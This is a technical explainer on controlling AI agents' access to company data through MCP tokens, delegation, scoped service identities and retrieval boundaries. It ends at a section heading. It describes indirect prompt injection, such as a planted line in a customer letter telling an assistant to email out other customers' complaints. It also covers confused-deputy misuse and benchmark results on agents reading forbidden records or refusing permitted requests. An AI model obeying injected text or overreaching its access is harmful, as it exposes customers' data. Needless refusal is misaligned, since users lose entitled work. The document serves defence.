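# Choosing between user identity pass-through, scoped service identities and retrieval boundaries for AI agent data access

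## How an agent reaches company data, and three ways to limit it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries it out. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe agents as usually having one or more models that plan the work, a memory, and a set of tools. A tool is a function that the program can run when the model selects it. Some tools, such as document searches and database queries, fetch information, and others change something, such as by sending an email or editing a file. Companies connect agents to their customer records, document stores and data warehouses so that employees can ask questions in everyday language.

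Most of those systems already have rules about who may read what. An agent sits between the employee and those rules, and it writes its own requests based on whatever text is in its context. A company that deploys an agent must therefore decide whose authority each request carries and where a request can be denied. The company can pass the user's identity through to the data system, give the agent a narrow identity of its own, or limit what a search or query can return.

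### One request, step by step

Suppose an account manager signs in to the company's assistant and types "summarise the open complaints about our largest customer". The application can identify her from her sign-in, but the text of her request doesn't pass her identity on to any other system.

The application sends the sentence to the model together with a description of the available tools. The model writes a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs it, because the model cannot open a database itself. Here the model needs at least two calls, because it must identify the largest customer before it can look for that customer's complaints. It might read a revenue table, settle on customer 4471, and then search the complaints for that number with the status "open". The account manager never mentioned revenue, and she may have no right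 to see it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that different routes to the same goal can touch different resources, and permission for one route need not cover another.

Tool calls increasingly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application that the employee uses the host. The host runs a separate client for each server it connects to, and each server offers tools for a particular system, such as the complaints database. Since the July version, each request is self-contained and includes the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between client and server can read the name and block the call.

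The client also attaches an access token, which an authorization server issues to show what its holder may do. A token has a scope, the kinds of operation it covers (such as `files:read`), and an audience, the service it is meant for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to reject any token with the wrong audience, so a payroll server should reject a token meant for the complaints server. The server returns error 401 when the token is missing or invalid, and 403 when the token is valid but its scope is too narrow.

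A valid token gets the call into the MCP server, which must then present another credential to query the complaints database. If the server logs in with a shared service account, the database applies that account's permissions and does not receive the identity of the account manager who made the request. *The Data Agent Stack*, a newsletter on building data agents, gives an example in which a correct query returns 42,871 rows from a customer-level table. The requester had no access to the table, but the agent's service identity did, and every component worked as designed.

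The data system can refuse requests itself. An access list records which people and groups may open a document, and many databases can apply an access rule to each row. Shared systems must also keep data separate between tenants, which are customers, departments or other groups. The complaint letters may be in a search index, which is a copy of their text arranged for fast lookup. The index does not enforce the access lists of the original letters unless someone has built it to.

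*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the levels at which a designer can narrow access: the tools visible to the model, the individual call, its arguments, the data returned, and the authority an agent hands to a helper agent. For the complaints request, a designer can narrow access at the following points along the path.

| Point on the path | Whose identity is present | What can be refused |
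|---|---|---|
| Host application | The signed-in employee's | Offering a tool to the model; running a call |
| Gateway or MCP server | Whichever identity the access token carries | A tool; a call with particular arguments |
| Database or search service | The employee's or a shared account's, depending on the credential | Tables, rows, columns, documents |
| Return of results to the model | The same as for the query | Sensitive fields, or results beyond a set number |

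An access check cannot remove results once they are in the model's context. *The Data Agent Stack* therefore puts the permission check before ranking and before the model reads anything. Otherwise, restricted text can affect the answer, later tool calls, logs and memory, even if a filter removes it from the final paragraph.

Adopting MCP does not turn these checks on, because authorization is optional in the protocol. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, 40.55% of which exposed tools with no authentication. That study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the token standard on which MCP authorization is based, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. It covered only servers that outsiders could reach, so it gives no rate for servers inside a company network. The findings are still reason enough to test a server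 before giving it access to the complaints database.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Customers wrote the complaints in the example, so one letter might include a line telling the assistant to collect every other customer's complaints and email them to an outside address. This is prompt injection, which means putting text where a model will read it in order to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Kim and colleagues call it direct when the attacker can write into the agent's input, and indirect when the text is in a web page, document or record that the agent later retrieves.

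Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. SQL injection can be properly fixed because a database can keep commands and data separate. David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models offer no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training and filtering can make an attack harder, but David C thinks there may never be a complete fix and suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

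The phrase comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident with a compiler at a commercial timesharing company. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the authority of whoever ran it, with no way to state which one applied to a given write. His remedy was to give the program a single object that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, so that a file named by the user would come with only the user's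 rights.

An agent with a broad service account is a confused deputy in this sense. It holds the account's authority so that it can serve the whole staff, but it may use that authority to act on one employee's request or a sentence planted by a customer. Even an account manager who asks in good faith for records she isn't entitled to see will get them.

A developer can write the access rule into the prompt, for example by telling the agent to show users only the complaints they may see. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) provides recent evidence on how well this works. It tested 11 model configurations on 100 office tasks, each in two versions. The request was the same in both (apart from wording differences in two older tasks), but a fact in the company's records made it permissible in one version and impermissible in the other. To pass, an agent had to finish the permitted work and avoid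 every forbidden read or action. The best configuration, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the time. Gemini 4 Neon scored within a point of it but failed in a different way. It never carried out a forbidden action, but in 34.3% of the impermissible cases it opened protected records before checking whether it was allowed to. Astra broke the rules in only 7.7% of the impermissible cases but refused 31.8% of the legitimate requests. Across all the models, 78.3% of the violations were premature reads.

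These rates probably overstate the trouble in everyday use, since Zhao and Lin selected tasks partly by how models performed on them, and 42 of the 100 tasks restricted reading. On a separate set of 12 tasks with restricted records, a short checklist of what to verify raised the success rates of all four models tested from between 30.6% and 86.1% to at least 97%. But Zhao and Lin treat the company's records as trustworthy and don't test prompt injection. An attacker who can write into the agent's context can add instructions that contradict the checklist. Zhao and Lin present the model's judgement as one layer alongside technical enforcement, which seems right, because a good prompt reduces careless requests but enforcement still has to refuse the rest.

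### Three controls and the questions they answer

With **user-context pass-through**, the data system receives the identity of the user behind each request and applies that user's permissions. In Microsoft's example, an application has permission to read every file in an organisation on behalf of a user called Tom, but it can open only the files that Tom could open himself. The application usually exchanges the user's token for a new one issued for the next service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids token passthrough, a shortcut in which the application forwards the original token unchanged to a service it was not issued for.

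A **scoped service identity** is an account that belongs to the agent itself, with permissions limited to its job. An agent that summarises complaints doesn't need permission to issue refunds, even if the employee using it has that permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how far an agent's permissions can exceed its purpose when the user's authority is the only limit. In its example, a coding assistant must summarise the open issues of one GitHub repository, which takes two read-only tools. A classic access token with the broad repository scope gives the assistant access to every repository the user can reach, and about 40 tools to use there, including 16 that can make changes.

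**What may this query return?** A retrieval boundary is a limit, enforced outside the model, on which documents or rows a search or query can return. In the complaints example, the search service could add a filter to every query so that it returns only results from the account manager's tenant and about customers in her portfolio, whatever the model had written. This can also work when the data system has no record of individual employees, for example if an index labels each document only by department.

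### Reach, and the rule for combining controls

A useful measure of an agent's access is its reach, meaning everything it could read or change if an attacker chose all its requests. Reach doesn't depend on how well the model behaves, so a better model doesn't change it. David C similarly warns that the impact of a prompt injection equals the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools. Parkinson and colleagues define "effective authority" in a similar way, as the operations on resources that an agent can cause a deployment to perform, and they treat the model and everything in its context as potentially hostile. A clean record of behaviour is therefore not enough when testing an agent, and Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to also examine the unauthorized effects that remain possible.

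When a request has to pass all three controls, only what all of them allow survives:

**reach = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ retrieval boundary**

Each term is a set of operations on particular items, such as "read complaint 1183", and ∩ gives the operations common to all the sets. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes the two-term case: an application with permission to update every profile in an organisation still does not let one user update another's. Wei and Xiong prove more generally that a call that crosses a chain of checks can have only the effects that every check permits, and that text in the agent's context can influence which of those effects occur but cannot add to them. The planted line in the complaint letter might still make the agent read the wrong complaint about customer 4471, or read it five times, but it could not make the agent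 read another customer's complaints if the boundary excludes them.

How much each term limits the agent depends on the case. A chief executive's permissions exclude very little, so an agent working for one gets most of its protection from the other two terms. A retrieval boundary restricts only reading, so only the user's permissions and the agent's can limit a refund or an outgoing email. The rule can also block legitimate requests, since an employee gets no answer from a table she is entitled to see if the agent's account lacks access to it.

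The rule holds only if something outside the model enforces each term. For example, if the model fills in the user's name as an argument of the tool call, an attacker who controls the model's output can fill in any name, and the first term grows to include every user's permissions. The name therefore has to come from the signed-in session. A customer filter that the model writes into its own query has the same weakness.

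A second path to the data is just as damaging. Each of the three terms narrows the agent's reach along a single path, but access through separate paths adds up. An agent that also holds a direct database password can therefore reach everything that password allows, however tightly the complaints server restricts access. Wei and Xiong's proofs accordingly assume that every effect passes through a check.

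Restrictions can also be lost between systems. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail. Because the credential is valid, the mail service would also deliver the summary to Bob.

Finally, an agent's reach may extend beyond its own permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) draws attention to agents that cannot open sensitive data themselves but can approve someone else's access to it, or can influence another agent that has access. If the complaints assistant can hand work to a finance agent, its reach includes whatever it can get the finance agent to do.

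## Passing the user's identity through to the data system

*From Identity Vacuum to Identity Driven Access Control*, a blog post by Lee for the database company Neo4j, demonstrates user-context pass-through with three people who ask the same assistant "What's the latest on Globex Inc?" The assistant sends the same query each time. A manager gets all three documents about the company, including a board memo and the analysts' private notes. An analyst gets the internal and public documents without the notes, and an outside reader gets only public material. The database finds a group name in each person's token, maps it to a database role, and leaves out whatever that role isn't allowed to see.

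Identity pass-through works only if each user's identity reaches the database. The application can send it by exchanging the user's token for a new one or by forwarding the original token, which is simpler but unsafe.

### The on-behalf-of exchange

When the account manager signs in, the company's authorization server issues a token whose audience is the complaints assistant. The complaints database should reject that token, so the assistant needs another one that still names her. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, set out the standard procedure, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, in January 2020:

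1. The assistant sends the account manager's token (the subject token) to the authorization server and authenticates with a credential of its own.
2. In the same request it names the service it wants to call and the scope it wants there. It can add an actor token, which identifies the assistant.
3. The authorization server validates the tokens and applies its policy on who may act for whom. The user's token can help here, because it may contain a `may_act` field naming the permitted agent.
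4. The authorization server issues a new token for the database.
5. The assistant presents the new token. The database checks that it is the intended audience and that the token hasn't expired, and then applies the account manager's permissions.

The table shows what the two tokens might contain for the complaints request, using the field names from RFC 8693.

| Field | What it records | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
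|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Who issued the token | Company authorization server | Company authorization server |
| `aud` | Which service it is for | Complaints assistant | Complaints database |
| `sub` | Which user it names | Account manager | Account manager |
| `act` | Which agent is acting | Absent (`may_act` permits the assistant) | Complaints assistant |
| `scope` | What it allows | Read and update complaints | Read complaints |

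The assistant's own credential in step 1 is optional under the standard, but a company should require it. Without it, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who steals a user's token can exchange it for tokens to other services.

If the request in step 2 names several services and several scopes, it asks for every scope at every service. For example, a request that lists read and update scopes for the complaints database and the billing system asks for permission to update billing records, even if the assistant only needs to read them. A separate exchange for each service avoids this.

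The new token has its own lifetime. In Jones and colleagues' delegation example, the user's token has 50 seconds left at the time of the exchange, and the new token lasts an hour. Cancelling the first token doesn't cancel the second unless the company has built a way to do that. In another of their examples, the new token lasts one minute, which is a better model for an agent that can request another.

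#### Impersonation and delegation

Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token names only the account manager, so the assistant's query is indistinguishable to the database from one she typed herself. The assistant gets this kind of token if it sends hers without an actor token. Under delegation, the new token names her as the subject and the assistant as the actor. Sending an actor token makes delegation possible, but the authorization server determines whether the new token names both.

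The authorization server can still restrict an impersonation token by limiting its scope and lifetime or allowing only one use. But the token doesn't identify the agent, so the database can't apply rules specific to it. With a delegation token, the database could block the assistant from reading complaints under legal review, even when the account manager is allowed to read them. The log would also record both the user and the software that acted, which an investigator needs after an incident. Delegation is therefore the better choice for agents wherever the data system can read the actor field.

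Delegation becomes less useful when one agent hands work to another. If a helper agent makes its own token exchange, the new token can list the helper as the current actor, with the assistant nested inside as an earlier one. Under RFC 8693, the data system must not base access decisions on earlier actors, which are listed only for information. A company that wants to keep complaints away from any delegation chain that includes a web-browsing agent has to enforce that rule elsewhere, for example when the authorization server decides whether to grant the exchange.

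### Microsoft Entra's version for agents

Entra, Microsoft's identity service, adds a second proof to the exchange. A company registers an agent identity blueprint, which holds the credentials, and creates individual agent identities under it, which have no credentials of their own. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how the blueprint and an agent identity work together when a signed-in user makes a request.

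The user signs in to a client application, which obtains a token, Tc, with the blueprint as its audience and sends it to the blueprint. The blueprint then presents its own credential to Entra and identifies which of its agents will act, and Entra returns a second token, T1. The agent sends both tokens to Entra and requests a scope at the data system. Entra checks that Tc's audience is the blueprint, that T1 belongs to the same blueprint, and that T1 identifies the agent making the request. If Tc has a different audience, such as Microsoft Graph, Entra returns the error AADSTS50013. If all the checks pass, Entra issues a token for the data system.

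Someone who steals Tc therefore also needs the blueprint's credential to complete the exchange. Microsoft advises against using a client secret, which works like a password, as that credential in production. It prefers a managed identity, whose credentials the platform stores and rotates automatically.

The final token contains the same kinds of information as the one in the table, but in different fields. According to Microsoft, `aud` identifies the service, `oid` the user, and `azp` or `appid` the agent, while `scp` lists the permissions the user has delegated. A value of 11 in `xms_act_fct` marks the actor as an agent. The same agent can also act on its own behalf, and `oid` then holds the agent's identifier instead of a user's. A data system should therefore check `idtyp` before it decides whose permissions to apply. Its value is "user" when the agent acts for a user and "app" when it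 acts for itself. Another field identifies the blueprint. Microsoft recommends logging this field but not using it to grant access, because many agents can share one blueprint.

A database that looks for the agent in the `act` field of RFC 8693 may not find it in an Entra token. In the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) describes this as a general problem: existing specifications provide the building blocks but no consistent way to represent the acting agent across different kinds of token. Until suppliers agree on one, a company has to check which field each of its data systems reads.

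Agents in Entra can't show a consent page, so an administrator approves permissions on the blueprint and the agents under it inherit them. This avoids many consent prompts, but a broad grant on the blueprint also expands the access of every agent that inherits it, up to what each user is allowed to do.

### Why MCP forbids forwarding the token

Lee recommends a design that skips the exchange. The user's sign-in token goes to the MCP server, which forwards it unchanged to the database for validation. This is token passthrough, which the MCP specification of 28 July 2026 forbids. Lee's aim is still sound, because the database can't identify the user when the server logs in with one static password.

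For forwarding to work, the database has to accept the same token that the client sends to the MCP server. Anyone who holds the token can then query the database directly and bypass the server's limits on the number or content of requests. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists further problems. The database's log may attribute a request to the wrong source, which slows an investigation. If the server forwards tokens without validating them, someone with a stolen token can use the server as a proxy to extract data. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one service can use the token to access the others.

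The specification therefore requires two tokens. The MCP server accepts only tokens meant for itself, and when it calls another system, it uses a separate token from that system's authorization server. The second token can still carry the user's identity, so an on-behalf-of exchange satisfies the requirement.

However, a shared service account also satisfies this rule, because Model Context Protocol requires the second token to be separate but doesn't require it to name the user. A server can follow the rule and still return rows that the user has no right to see, as in the earlier example from *The Data Agent Stack*. A company that wants user-context pass-through has to separately require that the token presented to the database name the user.

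#### How binding a token to one service prevents reuse

To bind a token to an MCP server, the client puts the server's address in the `resource` parameter when it requests authorization and again when it requests the token. The authorization server writes that address into the token as its audience, and the MCP server checks the audience on every call.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that fetches a board presentation from a company's file store. If the token isn't bound to a particular server, a malicious server that receives it could replay it at any other server that trusts the same login service and validates tokens carelessly. Binding puts the intended server's address in the token's audience field, so a second server rejects the token because the address doesn't match its own.

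If any of the three parties skips its step, the protection fails. The authorization server may not support the parameter, but the client must send it anyway. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that developers still widely omit both the parameter and the server's audience check, although the parameter has been mandatory since June 2025. A company can test its own servers by sending one server a valid token issued for another. The server should return error 401.

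Binding a token to a service doesn't stop a thief from using it there, so Model Context Protocol also recommends short lifetimes. Binding also doesn't prevent a mix-up attack, in which a hostile authorization server tricks the client into sending it a code or token from an honest one. To counter this attack, the July specification requires the client to compare any issuer named in a response with the one it expected. Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires clients to store their registration credentials separately for each authorization server and never to use them with a different one.

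### Vendors that do not recognise the company's login

Suppose some of the complaints are in a help-desk system run by an outside vendor. The vendor has its own accounts and authorization server, which doesn't accept the company's tokens, so token exchange won't work. The account manager has to give consent through the vendor herself, and a component other than the model has to hold the resulting token.

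Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) describes a way to do this through the user's browser:

1. The assistant calls a help-desk tool. The MCP server finds that it has no vendor token for the account manager, records that the pending request belongs to her, and returns a link.
2. The client shows her which site the link leads to and opens it only if she agrees.
3. The MCP server confirms that the person in the browser is the person who made the request. Otherwise an attacker could send the link to a colleague and attach the colleague's help-desk account to the attacker's own session.
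4. She signs in at the vendor and approves a set of permissions.
5. The vendor sends her browser back to the MCP server with a code, which the server trades for a token.
6. The server stores the token under her identity and uses it for her later requests.

The July 2026 version removed the identifier and completion notice that the earlier version attached to these requests. Vercel confirms that the new version still allows ordinary details to pass through a form in the client but requires credentials to go through the browser.

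The vendor's token never enters the client or the model's context, so a prompt injection can't make the agent print it. An injected agent can still call the help-desk tool, and the server will use the token for that call. The store also needs protection, because it gradually collects vendor tokens for much of the staff. When the server looks up a vendor token, it should take the user's identity from the verified access token, never from a tool argument the model fills in.

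#### Consent that leaks from one client to another

The MCP server may use a single fixed client ID with the vendor, however many client applications connect to it. After the account manager has approved access once, the vendor may leave a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again. Model Context Protocol explains how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker registers a client with the MCP server and sends her a link. When she opens it, the vendor's authorization server finds the cookie and skips its consent page, and the MCP server sends an authorization code to an address that the attacker registered. The attacker uses that code to get a token and act as her. To prevent this, the MCP server itself has to ask for consent for each client before it sends the user to the vendor.

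#### Letting the company decide once

Consenting to each vendor separately is tedious when a company uses ten of them. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, calls repeated consent prompts one of the biggest problems for companies that use MCP, and in June 2026 announced a stable extension that removes them. Before the extension, an administrator enabled a connection and every employee then had to authorise it, as Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains. With the extension, employees inherit access from the groups they already belong to.

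The vendor has to agree to trust the company's identity provider, the system that handles employee sign-in. That provider checks its policy and signs a short-lived statement that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server", as Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* puts it. The client exchanges the statement for an access token from the vendor's authorization server. Atlassian offers this arrangement in private beta. It validates the company's statement and then issues its own scoped token, so it still controls what the token allows.

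Cancelling access can take longer than a company expects. SlashID's *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer* notes that the signed statement in the specification's example expires after 300 seconds, while the access token obtained with it lasts 86,400 seconds (24 hours). If an administrator removes an employee's access at 14:05, a token issued at 14:02 can still work until 14:02 the next day. SlashID sells tools for detecting such problems, but the arithmetic is right. A company should ask each vendor how long its tokens last and whether it can cancel them early.

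### The dispute over copying a user's access

Lee warns that an agent can show people more than they are cleared to see. If an outside client and a senior manager get the same answer, the company has leaked data and may have broken rules that require controlled, auditable access to it. Lee therefore treats the user's own permissions as the natural limit, because the company already maintains them. Some products work only with a user's identity. Hazelle F (2026) needed one because the data agents in Microsoft's Fabric analytics service would not accept an application's own account, a problem described in the Microsoft support forum question *Is delegated authentication via OAuth2 OBO (on-behalf-of) supported for Foundry Agents?*

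The opposing argument is that a user's permissions are far too wide for an agent. syzygysys' *Why “Give the Agent the Same Access as the User”* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can read personnel records and legal files, query the finance systems and approve changes to live software. An agent that inherits all of this access starts with too much authority, because its limits are set by everything the employee could do rather than by what the task needs. The memo connects this to the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its function requires, and to European data protection law, which requires companies to process only the personal data necessary for each purpose. It also objects to agents reusing a person's token, because the company then can't show which agent did what.

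The memo's argument rests on laws and standards, and it reports no measurements. Its practical test sets a presumption against user-level access for any system with two of six features, which include calling external tools and handling personal data. The complaints assistant has both, as would almost any agent that a company connects to customer records, so the test is less selective than it looks. The memo is more useful in showing that its argument is weaker for an agent that only reads, works on one set of documents for a limited time, keeps nothing and can't take outside actions. Pass-through with little further narrowing of access is reasonable for such an agent.

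Lee and the memo disagree less than they appear to. Lee treats the user's permissions as the upper limit on the agent's access, and the memo objects to giving the agent all of those permissions. A company can keep Lee's limit and delegate only some of the user's permissions. The memo's preferred design gives the agent its own identity and records who delegated to it, and a delegation token under RFC 8693 contains both.

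#### Narrowing what the user delegates

The exchange is the obvious place to narrow access, because the assistant can request only read access to complaints even if the account manager may also close them or issue refunds. Under MCP, when a client first calls a server without a token, the server can list the scopes needed for that operation in its refusal, and the client requests only those. If a later operation needs more, the server returns a 403 error naming the missing scope, and the client can request a token that includes it. The protocol calls this step-up authorization.

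A first refusal that lists no scopes can undo the narrowing, because the client then requests every scope the server advertises. The Model Context Protocol's rationale is that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes it needs, and the user can decide on the consent page. But if the server advertises every possible scope, which the protocol lists as a common mistake, the agent gets full access on its first call. Whoever runs the server can prevent this by advertising a minimal list.

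Scopes also accumulate, because each step-up request should include the scopes the client already had. An agent that once needed to update a record can therefore still do so while it later reads untrusted letters. Giving it a new read-only token for the next task would remove that ability.

The third weakness is that an injected instruction can trigger the step-up. The attacker makes the agent attempt a refund, the server returns the name of the missing scope, and the account manager sees an approval page in the middle of her work. Dissanayaka observes that OAuth can show a grant is valid but not whether the agent should have requested it. The authorization server should have a fixed rule against granting scopes for actions the assistant never needs, so that blocking them doesn't depend on anyone reading the page carefully.

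Even a well-chosen scope is coarse because it usually describes a kind of operation. "Read complaints" covers every complaint the account manager can open, including those from customers unrelated to her question. Restricting the agent to customer 4471 requires a retrieval boundary. The data system must check the user's own permissions as well as the scope.

### Where pass-through fails

Pass-through reproduces any mistakes in the permissions it relies on. Suppose someone in personnel once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company. The account manager never knew the file existed, so the mistake did little harm. Her assistant can find it with one search, and every check will pass because she has permission to open it. A scope for reading files won't exclude the spreadsheet. The company has to correct the sharing settings, or keep the spreadsheet's folder out of the assistant's searches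 until they are corrected.

The method also assumes that the user is present. For background work, both RFC 8693 and Entra allow a client to hold a refresh token and use it to get new access tokens after the user has gone. This suits a job that belongs to one person, such as a nightly summary of the account manager's own complaints, but a job for a whole department is better run under the agent's own identity.

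Some data systems can't identify the user. A database may have a single login for all applications, or a search index may record departments but not people. The user's identity then stops at the last component that can use it, usually the MCP server, and that component has to restrict the query. Lee describes a static login in the server's settings as the default for most MCP servers, so a company should check what its database receives before assuming pass-through works.

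Model Context Protocol servers that run on an employee's own computer need a separate check. The protocol's authorization procedure does not cover servers that communicate through standard input and output, which read their credentials from the local environment instead. If a developer puts a personal access token there, the agent can do everything the token allows. SlashID notes that such a server never contacts the authorization server, so the company's identity provider has no record of it.

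Finally, an attacker can still do a lot of damage using only the user's own permissions. In an example from SlashID, the identity provider approves a token for reading chat messages at 14:02, and by 14:03 the agent has copied every channel. The token's signature, audience and scope are all valid, and the identity provider has no view of what the agent does with it. An instruction planted in a complaint letter could make the complaints assistant misuse its access in the same way. Pass-through would stop the assistant from reading records that the account manager can't open, but it could still collect every complaint she can open and, if it had an email tool, send them to the attacker.

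## Giving the agent its own narrowly scoped identity

Suppose the head of support wants an email every morning with the number of open complaints about each product. The report covers every customer and runs at 02:00, when nobody is signed in. A scoped service identity avoids two problems that would come with using an employee's stored refresh token. With the token, the report would stop when that employee left, and until then the agent's access would depend on that employee's role.

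### How an agent proves that it is itself

The older method is a shared service account with a key that doesn't expire. An administrator creates an account called "reporting", generates a key and pastes it into the settings of every program that needs it. The database accepts anyone who presents the key, so it can't distinguish the nightly report from a test script or someone who stole the key. The key works until somebody changes it, and people put that off because it can break every program that uses the key.

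Workload identity replaces the permanent key with evidence about the running program. (A workload is any running piece of software, such as a container or a scheduled job.) Under SPIFFE, an open standard for this, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. An administrator registers a name for the agent and the facts that identify it, such as the cluster it runs on and its software image.
2. When the agent starts, an identity service checks those facts with the platform instead of trusting the agent's own account of itself. This check is called attestation.
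3. If the facts match, the service issues a credential that contains the agent's name and expires soon, often within an hour.
4. The agent presents the credential to the data system, which verifies the signature and looks up what that name may do.
5. The identity service replaces the credential before it expires.

Nobody has to store a password, so there is none to leak from a settings file. Managed identities do the same job on Azure.

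Agents don't need a new protocol to have their own identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), applies existing workload standards to agents. Its writers work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. According to API Evangelist, a site that catalogues API standards, the draft requires each agent to have exactly one workload identifier and a credential cryptographically bound to it. SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* reports that the March version called static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". An IETF working group has adopted the draft, but it isn't yet a finished standard.

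#### Tokens that work only for their holder

Someone who steals an ordinary short-lived token can use it until it expires. Binding the token to a key prevents this. The agent keeps a private key on its own machine, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. The agent must then prove that it holds the private key whenever it uses the token. With mutual TLS, it does this when opening the encrypted connection. With a method called DPoP, it signs a small proof for each request. Someone who copies the token out of a log doesn't have the private key, so the data system rejects their requests.

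The protection from token binding depends on the workload identity behind it. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested an attacker who could present both the victim's token and its workload identity, and the token worked. Binding also doesn't restrain an agent that has read a planted instruction. That agent is using its own token and key on its own machine, so only the account's permissions limit what it can do.

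Entra agents also depend on their blueprint for credentials. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) confirmed in testing that only the blueprint holds them, so anyone who obtains a blueprint's credential may be able to act as any agent under it. A payroll agent and a lunch-menu agent shouldn't share a blueprint, even if one team built both.

### Two incidents with integration credentials

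In August 2025 an attacker stole credentials belonging to Drift, a website chat agent made by Salesloft. Companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Cloudflare (2025) used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but the stolen credential also gave access to the text of Cloudflare's support cases. Some customers had pasted secrets into those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them.

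The Salesloft Drift breach affected hundreds of companies. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August and attributes them to compromised tokens, not to a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare now changes its integration secrets weekly. It advises companies to give each integration only the access it needs and to tie the integration's sessions to known addresses.

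The second case involved Klue, which sells market intelligence to sales teams and connects to their other systems. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), on 11 June 2026 an attacker used a previously compromised GitHub access token to add code to Klue's integration service, and that code collected customers' Salesforce tokens. Klue has since blocked personal access tokens of that kind and moved to credentials that expire automatically. More than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected, according to the *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms.

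Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that Huntress, an affected customer, traced the attacker's first access to a long-dormant credential made for an integration prototype that Klue had abandoned. Klue doesn't mention the prototype in its summary, and the investigators couldn't determine how the attacker got the GitHub token.

Both attackers stole credentials and did not need to manipulate a language model. The cases are still relevant to agents, because agents connect to company systems through the same kinds of token. An agent with a broad, long-lived token has the same weakness, and an attacker can also misuse that token by manipulating the agent's model.

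### Scoping the identity, in order

An agent added to an existing application starts with whatever that application can already reach. Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*, by a consultancy that maintains old business software, describes service accounts created for one integration that now serve six. Each new integration widened the account's access, and nobody narrowed it again. Convective therefore starts by listing every credential the application holds. It then asks each provider what the credential can do now, since the original request may be years out of date, and revokes whatever nobody can justify. The company can then set up the agent's own identity. For the complaints report, the steps are:

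1. **Create one identity for one agent and one job.** The report gets its own account, even if the interactive complaints assistant runs the same code. A planted instruction in one job then can't use permissions granted for the other, and the log shows which job made each request.
2. **Start with read-only access.** If the job has to change something, grant that one operation. Microsoft suggests, for example, that an agent which opens support tickets should be able to create them but not administer the ticketing system. The report doesn't need an email tool at all, because ordinary software can send the finished counts to a fixed address.
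3. **Name the tables or collections, and the columns where possible.** The report needs each complaint's product, date and status. It doesn't need the letters. Leaving them out protects their contents and also removes the text in which a customer could plant an instruction. The same applies to infrastructure: Microsoft would give an agent that reads one store of secrets a reader role on that store only.
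4. **Set an expiry date for the grant as well as the credential.** A credential that lasts an hour is little protection if the agent can renew it forever. The grant itself might end after six months unless somebody renews it.
5. **Name a human owner.** This person confirms that the job is still needed and can switch it off. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, also wants a named business sponsor who accepts the risk, because nobody can discipline an agent.
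6. **Remove everything when the job ends.** The company deletes the account, cancels its tokens and removes its grants in outside systems. It should do this for failed prototypes too.

Step 5 can be difficult in Microsoft Entra, which lets a company assign each agent identity both an owner and a sponsor. In Compass Security's tests, sponsors had no technical control beyond adding more sponsors, so if a company names only a sponsor, that person may be unable to stop the agent. Blueprint owners could perform every action that Compass Security tried on a blueprint, including adding credentials, so an owner's account needs as much protection as the most powerful agent under that blueprint.

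Steps 4 to 6 are easy to neglect because the job keeps running without them. Convective cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which only 20% of organisations had a formal process for retiring and revoking API keys. It also cites research that found 47% of the identities used by software had not changed for more than a year.

### What Microsoft Entra blocks for agents

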